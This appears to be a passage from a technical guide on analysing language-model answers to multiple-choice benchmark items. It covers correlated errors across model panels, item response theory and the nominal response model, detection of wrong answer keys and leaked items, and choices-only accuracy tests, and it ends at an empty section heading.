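The 4% figure assumes that models make their errors independently and choose each distractor equally often. In practice they often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

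This makes the four matching errors less surprising. Suppose every item had one leading distractor, popular enough to produce 60% agreement between pairs. Each error would then have about a 75% chance of landing on that distractor, and all four would land on it nearly a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The rate at which the panel's errors coincide on other items is therefore a better baseline than random choice.

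Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. They also found more agreement among more accurate models, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. Accurate models may agree more because the items they still miss have the most convincing wrong options. Miskeyed items probably contribute too, since models that all choose the truly correct option will count as sharing an error.

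Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more agreement among 15 models on 305 four-option items. The models that failed an item chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60%, and it may include items that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. The shared errors also made majority voting less useful. The majority answer of all 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

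They also looked into the ten items that the fewest models got right. Five of these had defeated every model.

- Two depended on a document that the prompt didn't include.
- Two had "both" or "none" as the key, and the models tended to prefer a concrete option.
- One turned on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data.
- One had an option that gave a percentage as "thirty" in words and 10 in figures.
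- The other four were ambiguous, involved a contested doctrine or depended on details of a case or a recent rule.

In several of these items, the apparent shared gap in legal knowledge came from a problem with the item or the test conditions, so only some of the ten could support a claim about a misconception.

It is rare for every model in a large panel to miss the same multiple-choice item. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no questions that all of them missed in the multiple-choice versions of GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but found some when models had to answer GPQA questions without options. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, because with that many models, at least one is likely to guess the correct option. A multiple-choice item that the whole panel misses should be one of the first to check.

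### What counts as an examinee

Students who share a teacher still learn the subject separately, but a panel of 100 models may include several versions of one model, or models built from the same base. Counting each of these as a separate examinee makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel holds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, the effective number of independent votes is

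k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Simulated groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people's errors also overlap, but less. Asking the models to reason before they answered made their errors more alike.

An analyst shouldn't simply replace 100 models with 2.6 when calculating the uncertainty of a distractor count. The formula measures how much a majority vote is worth, and errors correlate in any group when some items are harder than others. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by annotator disagreement, explained only a small part of the correlation, but an item can be hard for models but not for people.

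Choosing one model per company seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.9, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not reduce shared mistakes by much. They study models that judge whether statements are true. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

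p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of the false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the second model then errs 25% of the time, the figure rises to 9.5%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared mistakes rose slightly.

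Removing near-duplicate models is still worthwhile. Developers don't always disclose how models are related, so the analyst should also look for pairs whose wrong answers match unusually often. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but found that the two chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A distractor count should treat that pair as one model.

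A single odd model can also distort the results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than their overall skill would predict. The strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies. A model like this raises the count for option A on nearly every item where A is a distractor. Because the model is weak, its choices also make those distractors appear to discriminate well. After Ali removed the effect of letter preference on guesses, a faint pattern remained, but it disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of closely related models.

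Most panels are also small. *Item analysis* (Rezigalla, Eleragi and colleagues, 2024) applied the 5% rule to an exam taken by 45 students, so at least three students had to choose a distractor for it to pass. A distractor that 10% of such students would choose in the long run would still fail in about one in six classes of that size. With 15 models, 5% is less than one model, so a single misread reply is enough to make a distractor pass on frequency. The top and bottom 27% of such a panel are four models each, and one changed answer moves the discrimination index by 0.25. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 189 models, which is large enough to fit a curve for each option showing how often models of different ability choose it.

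Leaving out each developer's models in turn and recalculating is one way to check whether models from the same developer drive a result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* did this for 122 models from 17 developers on the MMLU-Pro items. The new discrimination values correlated with the original ones at 0.997 on average, so no single developer was driving them. This doesn't show that the models are independent, and it concerns right and wrong answers, which are far more numerous than choices of any one distractor. If four models choose a distractor and three of them come from one developer, leaving that developer out removes most of the evidence.

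Running each model many times at a temperature above zero doesn't add examinees to a small panel, because the model's knowledge stays the same between runs and only the random draws change. If an analyst treated 100 runs of one model as a class, the "strong" half would just be the runs with luckier draws, and a distractor's discrimination should be near zero even if that distractor separates different models well.

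Ali tested this with 12 sets of repeated runs in which every answer had its own random seed, the number that starts the random draws. None of the sets showed detectable groups of questions that the model got right or wrong together. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, so an analyst could easily mistake an effect of the test procedure for a pattern in what the model knows.

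If a model chooses distractor A in 90 of 100 repeated runs, its preference for A is stable, whereas an even spread over the options suggests guessing. The model still gets only one row in the panel's table, and that row can hold the share of runs in which it chose each option.

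## Fit a model of how option choice changes with ability

The discrimination index can miss a distractor that mainly mid-scoring models choose, because about as many of the models choosing it are in the top half of the panel as in the bottom half. Item response theory replaces the two halves with a continuous scale. It estimates an ability, θ, for each examinee and fits a curve for each item that shows how the chance of a right answer changes with θ.

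We can't observe θ directly, so we have to estimate it from the same answers we use to fit the curves. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a common procedure for this. The program holds the item parameters fixed and finds the abilities that best fit the recorded answers, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best-fitting item parameters. It repeats these two steps until the values settle.

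The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every ability and every item difficulty changes none of the predicted probabilities, so analysts often set the panel's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation above this panel's average, and the same model would get a lower value in a stronger panel.

### The curve for right answers

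The two-parameter logistic curve gives the probability of a right answer as

P(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, explains the two parameters. The difficulty b is the ability at which an examinee has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The discrimination a sets how steep the curve is, so it serves a similar purpose to the point-biserial correlation. If b = 0 and a = 1, models with ability θ = −1, 0 and 1 get the item right 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 12%, 50% and 88%.

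At low ability this curve falls towards zero, which is wrong for an item that anyone can guess. The three-parameter curve adds a floor, g:

P(θ) = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of this formula, in which an examinee knows the answer with the probability given by the two-parameter curve and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability g. This is the same model that underlies the correction for guessing, except that the share of known answers now depends on ability. Neither accounts for examinees who rule out some wrong options before guessing.

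The floor is hard to estimate because only examinees who know almost nothing about an item reveal it. Suppose ten models in a panel are that weak. The standard error of their success rate is about 14 percentage points, so a true floor of 25% could easily show up as 10% or 40%. On an easy item there may be no such models at all. The other two parameters can then make up for a wrong floor, as these two curves show:

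| Curve | θ = −3 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, a = 1, b = −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Floor 0.25, a = 1.1, b = −0.45 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

From θ = −1 upwards, the curves are never more than two percentage points apart. Data from a panel without weaker models couldn't distinguish them, although they have different floors and difficulties.

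Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, prove that if all items have the same discrimination, different sets of abilities, difficulties and floors can fit equally well. In that case, more data won't show which set is right. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* mentions a common fix, which is to set the floor from the number of options, k. But a good distractor can pull weak models below chance, and a floor fixed at 1/k can't fit below-chance performance. When Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, varied the constraints on their fit, fixing the floor at chance hurt their detection of wrong answer keys the most.

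### One curve for each option

The curves so far treat all wrong answers alike. In 1972, Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, proposed a formula, now known as the nominal response model, that gives every option a curve of its own. An examinee chooses option k with a probability proportional to exp(a_k θ + c_k), so

P_k(θ) = exp(a_k θ + c_k)/Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j),

where the sum runs over all the options. The intercept c_k sets how attractive the option is at θ = 0, and the slope a_k sets how its appeal changes with ability, relative to the other options. Only the differences between options matter, so by convention the slopes sum to zero and so do the intercepts.

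Take an item with three options, the key first, with slopes a = (1, 0, −1) and intercepts c = (0, 0.5, −0.5). At θ = 0 the three exponentials are 1, 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to 3.26. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. The same steps at other abilities give this table:

| Option | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
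| Second option | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Third option | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The third option is the most likely choice below θ = −1, the second between −1 and 0.5, and the key above 0.5. The discrimination index understates how informative the second option is. In a panel with a bell-shaped spread of abilities, about 39% of the top half and 45% of the bottom half would choose it, for an index of only −0.06. Yet choosing it is good evidence that a model is neither very weak nor very strong.

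The slopes also provide a ranking of the wrong answers. Smith and Bendjilali discuss studies that rank incorrect responses to multiple-choice physics tests in this way, and argue mathematically that the ranking should use the slopes and ignore the intercepts. In the example, the second option is a "better" wrong answer than the third at every ability level, however many examinees choose it. "Better" here means only that examinees who choose it tend to have higher θ.

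*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the key's curve is generally not a two-parameter logistic when there are more than two options. In a two-parameter logistic, the log-odds of a right answer rise by the same amount for every unit of θ. In the example, they rise by 1.5 per unit between −2 and 0, where both distractors are often chosen, and by 1.1 per unit between 0 and 2, where only one still is.

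Bock's formula has no guessing floor, which is a weakness for multiple choice. At θ = −2 it gives the key a probability of 0.02, although a blind guesser would choose the key a third of the time. At still lower abilities, it predicts that nearly everyone chooses the third option. Real models that know nothing about an item may instead spread their guesses across the options or choose one letter more often.

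### How much a wrong answer adds

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate ability θ. It is high where a small change in θ would noticeably change the probabilities of the answers. If answers to different items are independent at a given θ, the information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly one over the square root of the total.

Under Bock's formula, an item's information at a given ability is the variance of its options' slopes, with each option weighted by its probability. At θ = 0 in the example, the mean slope is 0.31 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 + 0.19 × (−1) = 0.12 and the mean of the squared slopes is 0.49, so the information is 0.49 − 0.12² = 0.48.

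If the scorer records only right or wrong, an item's information is P′²/(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing the key and P′ is the slope of P against θ. At θ = 0, P is 0.31 and P′ is 0.27, so the information is 0.27²/(0.31 × 0.69) = 0.34. Recording which distractor was chosen would add 0.14. On a test of 100 such items, the standard error of θ for an average model would be 0.14 if the scorer recorded the option chosen and 0.17 if it recorded only right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring would need about 140 items to reach the same precision.

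The gain depends heavily on ability:

| Information in the example item | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Right or wrong only | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Recording the chosen option quadruples the information about a weak model's ability but adds only about 5% for a strong model, which seldom chooses a distractor. Bock found much the same with people on twenty vocabulary items. Scoring every option gave much more precise estimates for examinees below the median ability and about equal precision for those above it. The method is therefore of limited use for comparing the best models.

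Fisher information also helps with choosing items. A steep item may separate weak models from strong ones very well but fail to separate two strong ones, because both get it right. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selected items from 11 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with a ranking based on human votes. Without the weak models, the remaining models all scored the same on the 400 items with the highest discrimination. Agreement with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.24 for the whole set of items and 0.90 for the 1,000 items with the highest information. That is a big improvement, but on a small sample. The figures match a group of seven models in which the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from eight to one, out of 21.

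### Bock's formula with 189 models

In August 2026, Fei and colleagues published what they describe as the first application of the nominal response model to language models. They collected the answers of 189 models to 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks and adapted Bock's formula into a version called LLM-NRM. They recorded each model's first-token probabilities for all the options instead of only the option it chose.

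They added three terms for each model, to keep its habits from passing as ability:

- Sharpness multiplies all of a model's preferences by the same number. Doubling them in the example moves the probabilities at θ = 0 from 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19 to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the model looks more confident.
- Position preference adds a bonus or penalty for each letter, whatever the option contains.
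- Fallback guessing takes over gradually when an item is too hard for a model. The further the item's difficulty lies above θ, the more the formula replaces the model's preferences among the contents with its habitual spread over the letters.

To test the result, Fei and colleagues hid a fifth of the model–item pairs at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. They also compared θ with the ratings of 48 of the models on Arena.ai, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies to open-ended prompts.

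| Method | Chosen option predicted correctly | Rank correlation with Arena ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | not applicable | 0.866 |
| Best formula using right and wrong only | 64.3% | 0.885 |
| Bock's formula, chosen option | 67.0% | 0.831 |
| Bock's formula, option probabilities | 65.7% | 0.766 |
| LLM-NRM | 70.7% | 0.920 |

LLM-NRM was also slightly better at predicting whether an answer would be right than the best formula that used only right/wrong scores (84.0% versus 82.3%). Most of its advantage is in predicting which wrong option a model will choose.

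Bock's original formula gives model rankings that match Arena's less closely than plain accuracy does, and it does worse with the full probabilities than with the chosen option alone. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Fei and colleagues, similarly reports that ability estimates were more reliable with right-or-wrong scoring than with option probabilities, probably because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated. An analyst who can't fit the extra terms should therefore use the chosen options rather than the probabilities.

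It is less clear what each extra term measures. Removing any one term worsens prediction of the chosen option by at most 0.3 percentage points, but removing all of them worsens it by five. This suggests that the terms partly substitute for one another, so a fitted position preference shouldn't be taken as a clean measure of a model's bias toward the letter A.

The gap between 0.920 and 0.866 is also somewhat uncertain. The bootstrap standard deviations (from repeatedly resampling the 48 models) are 0.015 and 0.024, so the gap would be about two standard errors if the two figures were independent. Both figures come from the same models, so the comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than that.

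#### Ability from errors alone

Fei and colleagues then estimated the ability of held-out models from their wrong answers only. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the one based on all the information. Estimates from right and wrong alone reached 0.979, so knowing which items a model missed is still worth more than knowing which distractors it chose. A 0.943 is nonetheless remarkable for data that a normal score throws away. (The test isolates the choice of distractor only if the calculation uses each distractor's probability given that the answer is wrong. Otherwise every error also reveals that the model failed that item.)

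They also calculated that the choice of distractor adds 101% to the average item's Fisher information. This is the figure most open to doubt. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, found that a real test had more information under Bock's formula than under the three-parameter curve, then showed with simulations that the gain was an artefact of a formula unsuited to multiple choice. A related formula did yield more information than the three-parameter curve, but only when the popularity of distractors rose and then fell with ability, which is rare in data from people.

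LLM-NRM has a guessing term, which answers part of this criticism, but the 101% figure comes from Bock's part of the formula, without that term. The panel also includes models from as early as 2019 and as small as 70 million parameters, and the choice of distractor adds most for weak models. The gain would probably be much smaller for a panel of current leading models.

Language models may still differ from students in this respect. Fei and colleagues counted the distractors that are the most likely choice at some level of ability, and many recent benchmarks have more than one such distractor per item. If two distractors are each the most likely choice at some level and the key is the most likely at the highest levels, the probability of choosing one of the distractors has to rise and then fall with ability, like that of the second option in the example. However, this evidence comes from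 the fitted curves, whose shape is in dispute. Plotting the raw share of models that chose each distractor within narrow bands of ability would be a better test.

#### The 41-item subset

The fitted items can also make a much shorter test. Fei and colleagues used the 41 most informative items for a new model, about one in 770, and got a ranking that had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the full-set ranking. This means that about one pair of models in 13 changes places, which is good enough to place a new model roughly but not to decide between two closely ranked models. A fixed set of 41 items would also be easy to leak.

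Fei and colleagues switched off written reasoning, so all of these results come from models that answered immediately. Takayama and Shimizu note that a model that reasons first may have no usable next-token probability for the correct option, so the full method doesn't carry over to the way people now use the strongest models. Some providers returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and Fei and colleagues assigned a probability of zero to any option missing from that list. They also assumed a single dimension of ability across 14 benchmarks that range from medical exams to social common sense.

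### Items that do not fit

Once an item has a curve, an analyst can look for answers that depart from it. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses this idea. If a single ability explains the answers, each item's statistics should fall within a predictable range, and an expert reviews the items outside it.

A wrong answer key can make the share of "right" answers fall as ability rises. Suppose the key for the three-option item wrongly marks the third option as correct. The share of "right" answers then falls from 72% at θ = −2 to 19% at θ = 0 and 1% at θ = 2. A model that allows only rising curves can't fit this pattern, and often treats the item as very hard. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) checked 5,984 MMLU items against a re-annotation that had found errors in 374 of them. Those 374 items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. A list of a benchmark's hardest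 items will therefore contain many items with errors.

Land and Bikel separate the two kinds with a four-parameter curve, which adds a ceiling, d, for the chance that even an extremely able model gives the keyed answer:

P(θ) = g + (d − g)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

They fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. The first curve rises with ability, and the second falls. They then subtract the first fit's average log-likelihood from the second's and flag the item if the result is positive. In the miskeyed example, with equal numbers of models at θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the best-fitting non-falling curve is a flat line at 28%. Its average log-likelihood is about −0.59, and the falling curve's is about −0.40, so the item scores +0.19.

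They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 judge which answer keys were wrong. Excluding items where either answer was defensible, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items had a wrong key. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the items that weren't flagged. One of the wrong keys marked as correct a reply stating that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

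Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models missed the keyed answer is much simpler and did almost as well, at 91.5% for the top 200. That count is a sensible first step for an analyst who already has the panel's table of answers.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence about exams than it seems, because most of the flagged items come from tests in which a model picks the better of several replies. Only 32 of the 874 come from the study's three ordinary multiple-choice tests. GPT-5.4's judgments also aren't independent of the method, because both depend on which answers strong models treat as correct. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule out a mistake that strong models share.

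The size of the panel matters as well. Land and Bikel thinned theirs out while keeping its range of ability, and measured how many of the 100 highest-scoring items had wrong keys:

| Models in the panel | Wrong keys among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98.0% |
| 57 | 97.0% |
| 29 | 90.0% |
| 15 | 85.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% |

A flagged item may also be sound. On GPQA Diamond, the method flagged six of 165 items, which Land and Bikel counted as false alarms because experts had validated the answers. One is about the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The correct answer includes two of the listed problems, and the most-chosen wrong answer includes the same two plus a third. Weak models guessed on such items, while strong models converged on a plausible distractor. As with the counts of chosen options, a specialist has to judge whether the item is sound or its key is wrong.

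#### Signs of leaked items

If items have leaked, a model may do better on them than its θ predicts. On 20 items like the worked example, a model at θ = −2 should get about 0.4 right on average. If it gets ten right, something other than θ is helping it. It may have memorised the items, but it may also have found a cue or know that subject unusually well.

Wrong keys make a sharper test, since knowledge of the subject gives a model no reason to choose them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the keys of flagged items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It is a reward model, trained to score replies by how much people would like them, and its developers used 40 million comparisons drawn from public data. Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to look for overlap between that data and the benchmarks rather than as proof of it, because the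 model might instead have learned the same flawed habits as the people and programs that made the keys.

Zhou and colleagues instead look for leaked items. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling. An unusually high floor means that even weak models tend to succeed, which they treat as a possible sign of contamination. They treat a low ceiling as a sign of a flawed question. Several benchmarks had many items with high floors, and GPQA Diamond was among the benchmarks with low ceilings.

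These readings rest on very little data per item. The panel had 12 models, four of them weak, and the benchmarks had 41,871 items. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, so on average more than ten items share each pattern. Items with the same pattern can't be told apart from the answers, so any difference between their estimated floors must come from the fitting. If all four weak models get an item right, it may have leaked, contain a cue or be easy.

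Zhou and colleagues showed that their estimates stay fairly stable when the set of items changes, but the greater worry is that the estimates might change with a different dozen models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that the original method gives no margins of error for its estimates, and adds them for ability and difficulty. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested this kind of estimator and three others on simulated answers in 18,000 conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable results for items and rankings when the panel of models was small or the distribution of their abilities was far from bell-shaped.

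Misfit can also reveal a leaked item only if some models have memorised it and others have not. If every model in the panel has memorised an item, the item looks easy. If mainly the strong models have memorised it, the curve becomes steeper and the item appears to discriminate unusually well, so an analyst who selects items by discrimination would keep it. Finding leaks like these requires direct tests for contamination.

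### Ability and understanding

Reading θ as understanding is an interpretation that the fit alone doesn't support, even when the wrong answers line up in a sensible order. Fei and colleagues make a similar interpretation of a science item whose key is "the Sun" when they describe the distractor "Saturn" as reflecting partial knowledge. The fit can show at which level of ability models tend to choose Saturn, but the idea that these models have part of the relevant knowledge comes from someone's reading of the item.

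The formula can't separate knowledge from a skill at recognising answers. Suppose an option's appeal equals a_k K + r_k R + c_k, where K is a model's knowledge and R is its skill at spotting the key from cues in the options. If K and R rise together in stronger models, so that R = K across the panel, the appeal becomes (a_k + r_k)K + c_k, which is Bock's formula with the slopes added together. The slopes of 1, 0 and −1 in the example could come entirely from knowledge, or they could be the sum of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 from knowledge and 0.8, 0 and −0.8 from recognition. Both cases would give the same probabilities at every θ, the same Fisher information and the same accuracy on held-out answers.

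The correlation of 0.920 between θ and Arena ratings is some evidence that θ doesn't reflect only tricks with options, because people on Arena judge open-ended replies. But larger and newer models tend to improve at many things at once, so a θ made up largely of recognition could still rank the 48 models in much the same order as their open-ended answers do.

The two skills probably don't improve at exactly the same rate, in which case a single ability should fit some items badly. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared models of equal ability from different families. With Llama models as the reference, 30% of items behaved noticeably differently for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. A model's family therefore affects which items it gets right, even at equal θ. The cause could be different training data, different sensitivity to cues, or leaks that affected only some families.

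Fitting several abilities at once can separate skills that vary independently. BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2, does this. On the WildJailbreak safety test, it associated the harmful prompts more closely with safety and the harmless ones more closely with general reasoning. The fit groups items that go together, but a person still has to read them to decide what each group measures.

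Takayama and Shimizu define ability narrowly, as performance on one benchmark under one testing procedure, and warn against treating it as general reasoning competence. When they combined MMLU answers from two leaderboards with different testing procedures, the ability estimates shifted systematically between the two. If recognition and knowledge rise together in every available model, testing more models won't separate them, and the evaluator has to change the items.

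## Withhold the question, then withhold the options

The simplest way to change an item is to remove part of it. Showing the model only the options measures choices-only accuracy, and showing it only the question measures option-free accuracy. Both tests can reuse an existing benchmark, though the second also needs a way to grade free-form answers.

### Show only the options

Researchers had tested datasets with partial inputs for years, usually by training a classifier on part of each example. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, turned the idea into a prompt for language models. The test has three steps:

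1. Delete the stem, shuffle the options and ask the model for the best answer.
2. Compare its accuracy with chance. If the options keep their original order and one letter is the key more often than the rest, the fairer comparison is the accuracy of always choosing that letter.
3. Allow for luck. On 1,000 four-option items, blind guessing scores 25% with a standard error of 1.4 points, so anything above about 28% is unlikely to be luck. On the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, the threshold is about 31%.

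Balepur and colleagues gave four downloadable models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the model did better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so models may be able to identify the correct answer by its style.

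They then tested whether memorisation was the cause by showing the stem with four copies of the key, with four blank options or with no options, and asking for the letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well, and none clearly did. But a model that remembered only the wording of the answer would also fail, because the wording doesn't help it choose between the letters in any of these versions. Leaked items therefore remain a possible cause of choices-only success.

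Next, they asked the models to judge each option on its own as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so comparing the options was helping the models.

Finally, they had the models guess the missing question and then answer it. They read 50 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the guessed question, and in 18 of those the guess had the same meaning as the original question. They also read 50 wrong answers, and none of those guesses matched the original in meaning. So the model had inferred the real question in about a third of its correct answers, and the rest need a different explanation.

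### How much the options give away

A prompt shows what a model does with the options unaided. Training a classifier on them gives a better idea of how much information they contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the key from the options alone and tested it on items held out from training. The last column here applies the correction for guessing, so that 0% means chance and 100% means a perfect score:

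| Benchmark | Options per item | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, but they reveal more about the correct answer, probably because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors and the classifier learned to recognise its style. Without training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. A trained classifier can therefore find cues that an ordinary model would miss, so its score is weak evidence of how any other model answers the full item.

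Filtering a benchmark may not remove all the cues that reveal its answers. Models prompted with the options alone did worse on GoldenSwag, a filtered subset of HellaSwag, than on the full HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better.

Removing a cue from every item is easy to confuse with removing the items that contain it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exams, argues that only the first remedy leaves the measurement intact.

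### Shortcut or reconstructed question

High choices-only accuracy doesn't show how the model found the key. With the original recycling item, a model may choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it may detect that the other three options don't belong in household recycling, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer the guessed question.

BenchMarker is meant to distinguish shortcuts from correct answers that a model reaches by inferring the missing question. Balepur and colleagues have GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reason from the options, choose an answer and then guess the question. Another model compares the guess with the real question. The toolkit counts a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. It then combines the results for the three models by majority vote. On TruthfulQA, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but only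 6% of the items counted as shortcuts. Across the 12 benchmarks, the share of shortcuts ranged from 4% to 23%.

Even those shares may be too high, because a lucky guess also counts as a shortcut. Suppose the options contain no cues, the three models guess blindly and independently, and an item needs two correct guesses to earn a flag. With four options, that happens

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 16%

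of the time. A benchmark without a single cue could therefore have a shortcut share of about 16%. The comparison of questions adds some error too. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with human labels 82% of the time (κ = 0.61).

When shown whole items, the ten models averaged 77% on both the flagged and the unflagged ones, and removing the flagged items didn't change their ranking. If the flagged shortcuts had inflated ordinary scores, the models should have done better on the flagged items.

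#### What reasoning traces add

Reasoning models write out a trace of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives some idea of how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-dataset combinations when models saw the full items (the paper's introduction says 27), but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Giving GPT-5 Mini more reasoning effort raised its options-only accuracy only slightly. All the models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

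One researcher then read 180 traces from ARC and found five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- describing a pattern, for example that three of the options are non-renewable resources
- guessing the original question
- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

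The traces behind correct answers used shallow cues less often than those behind wrong ones. When a trace guessed the question, the guess matched the original for 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers.

A trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks: the models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, GPT-5 could predict the answer from the trace over 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. These results make the traces usable evidence, but a model that chose its answer first and justified it afterwards could still pass all three checks.

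Traces are also useful for repairing items. In one ARC item, the test-taker must choose what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

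#### Cheating or competence

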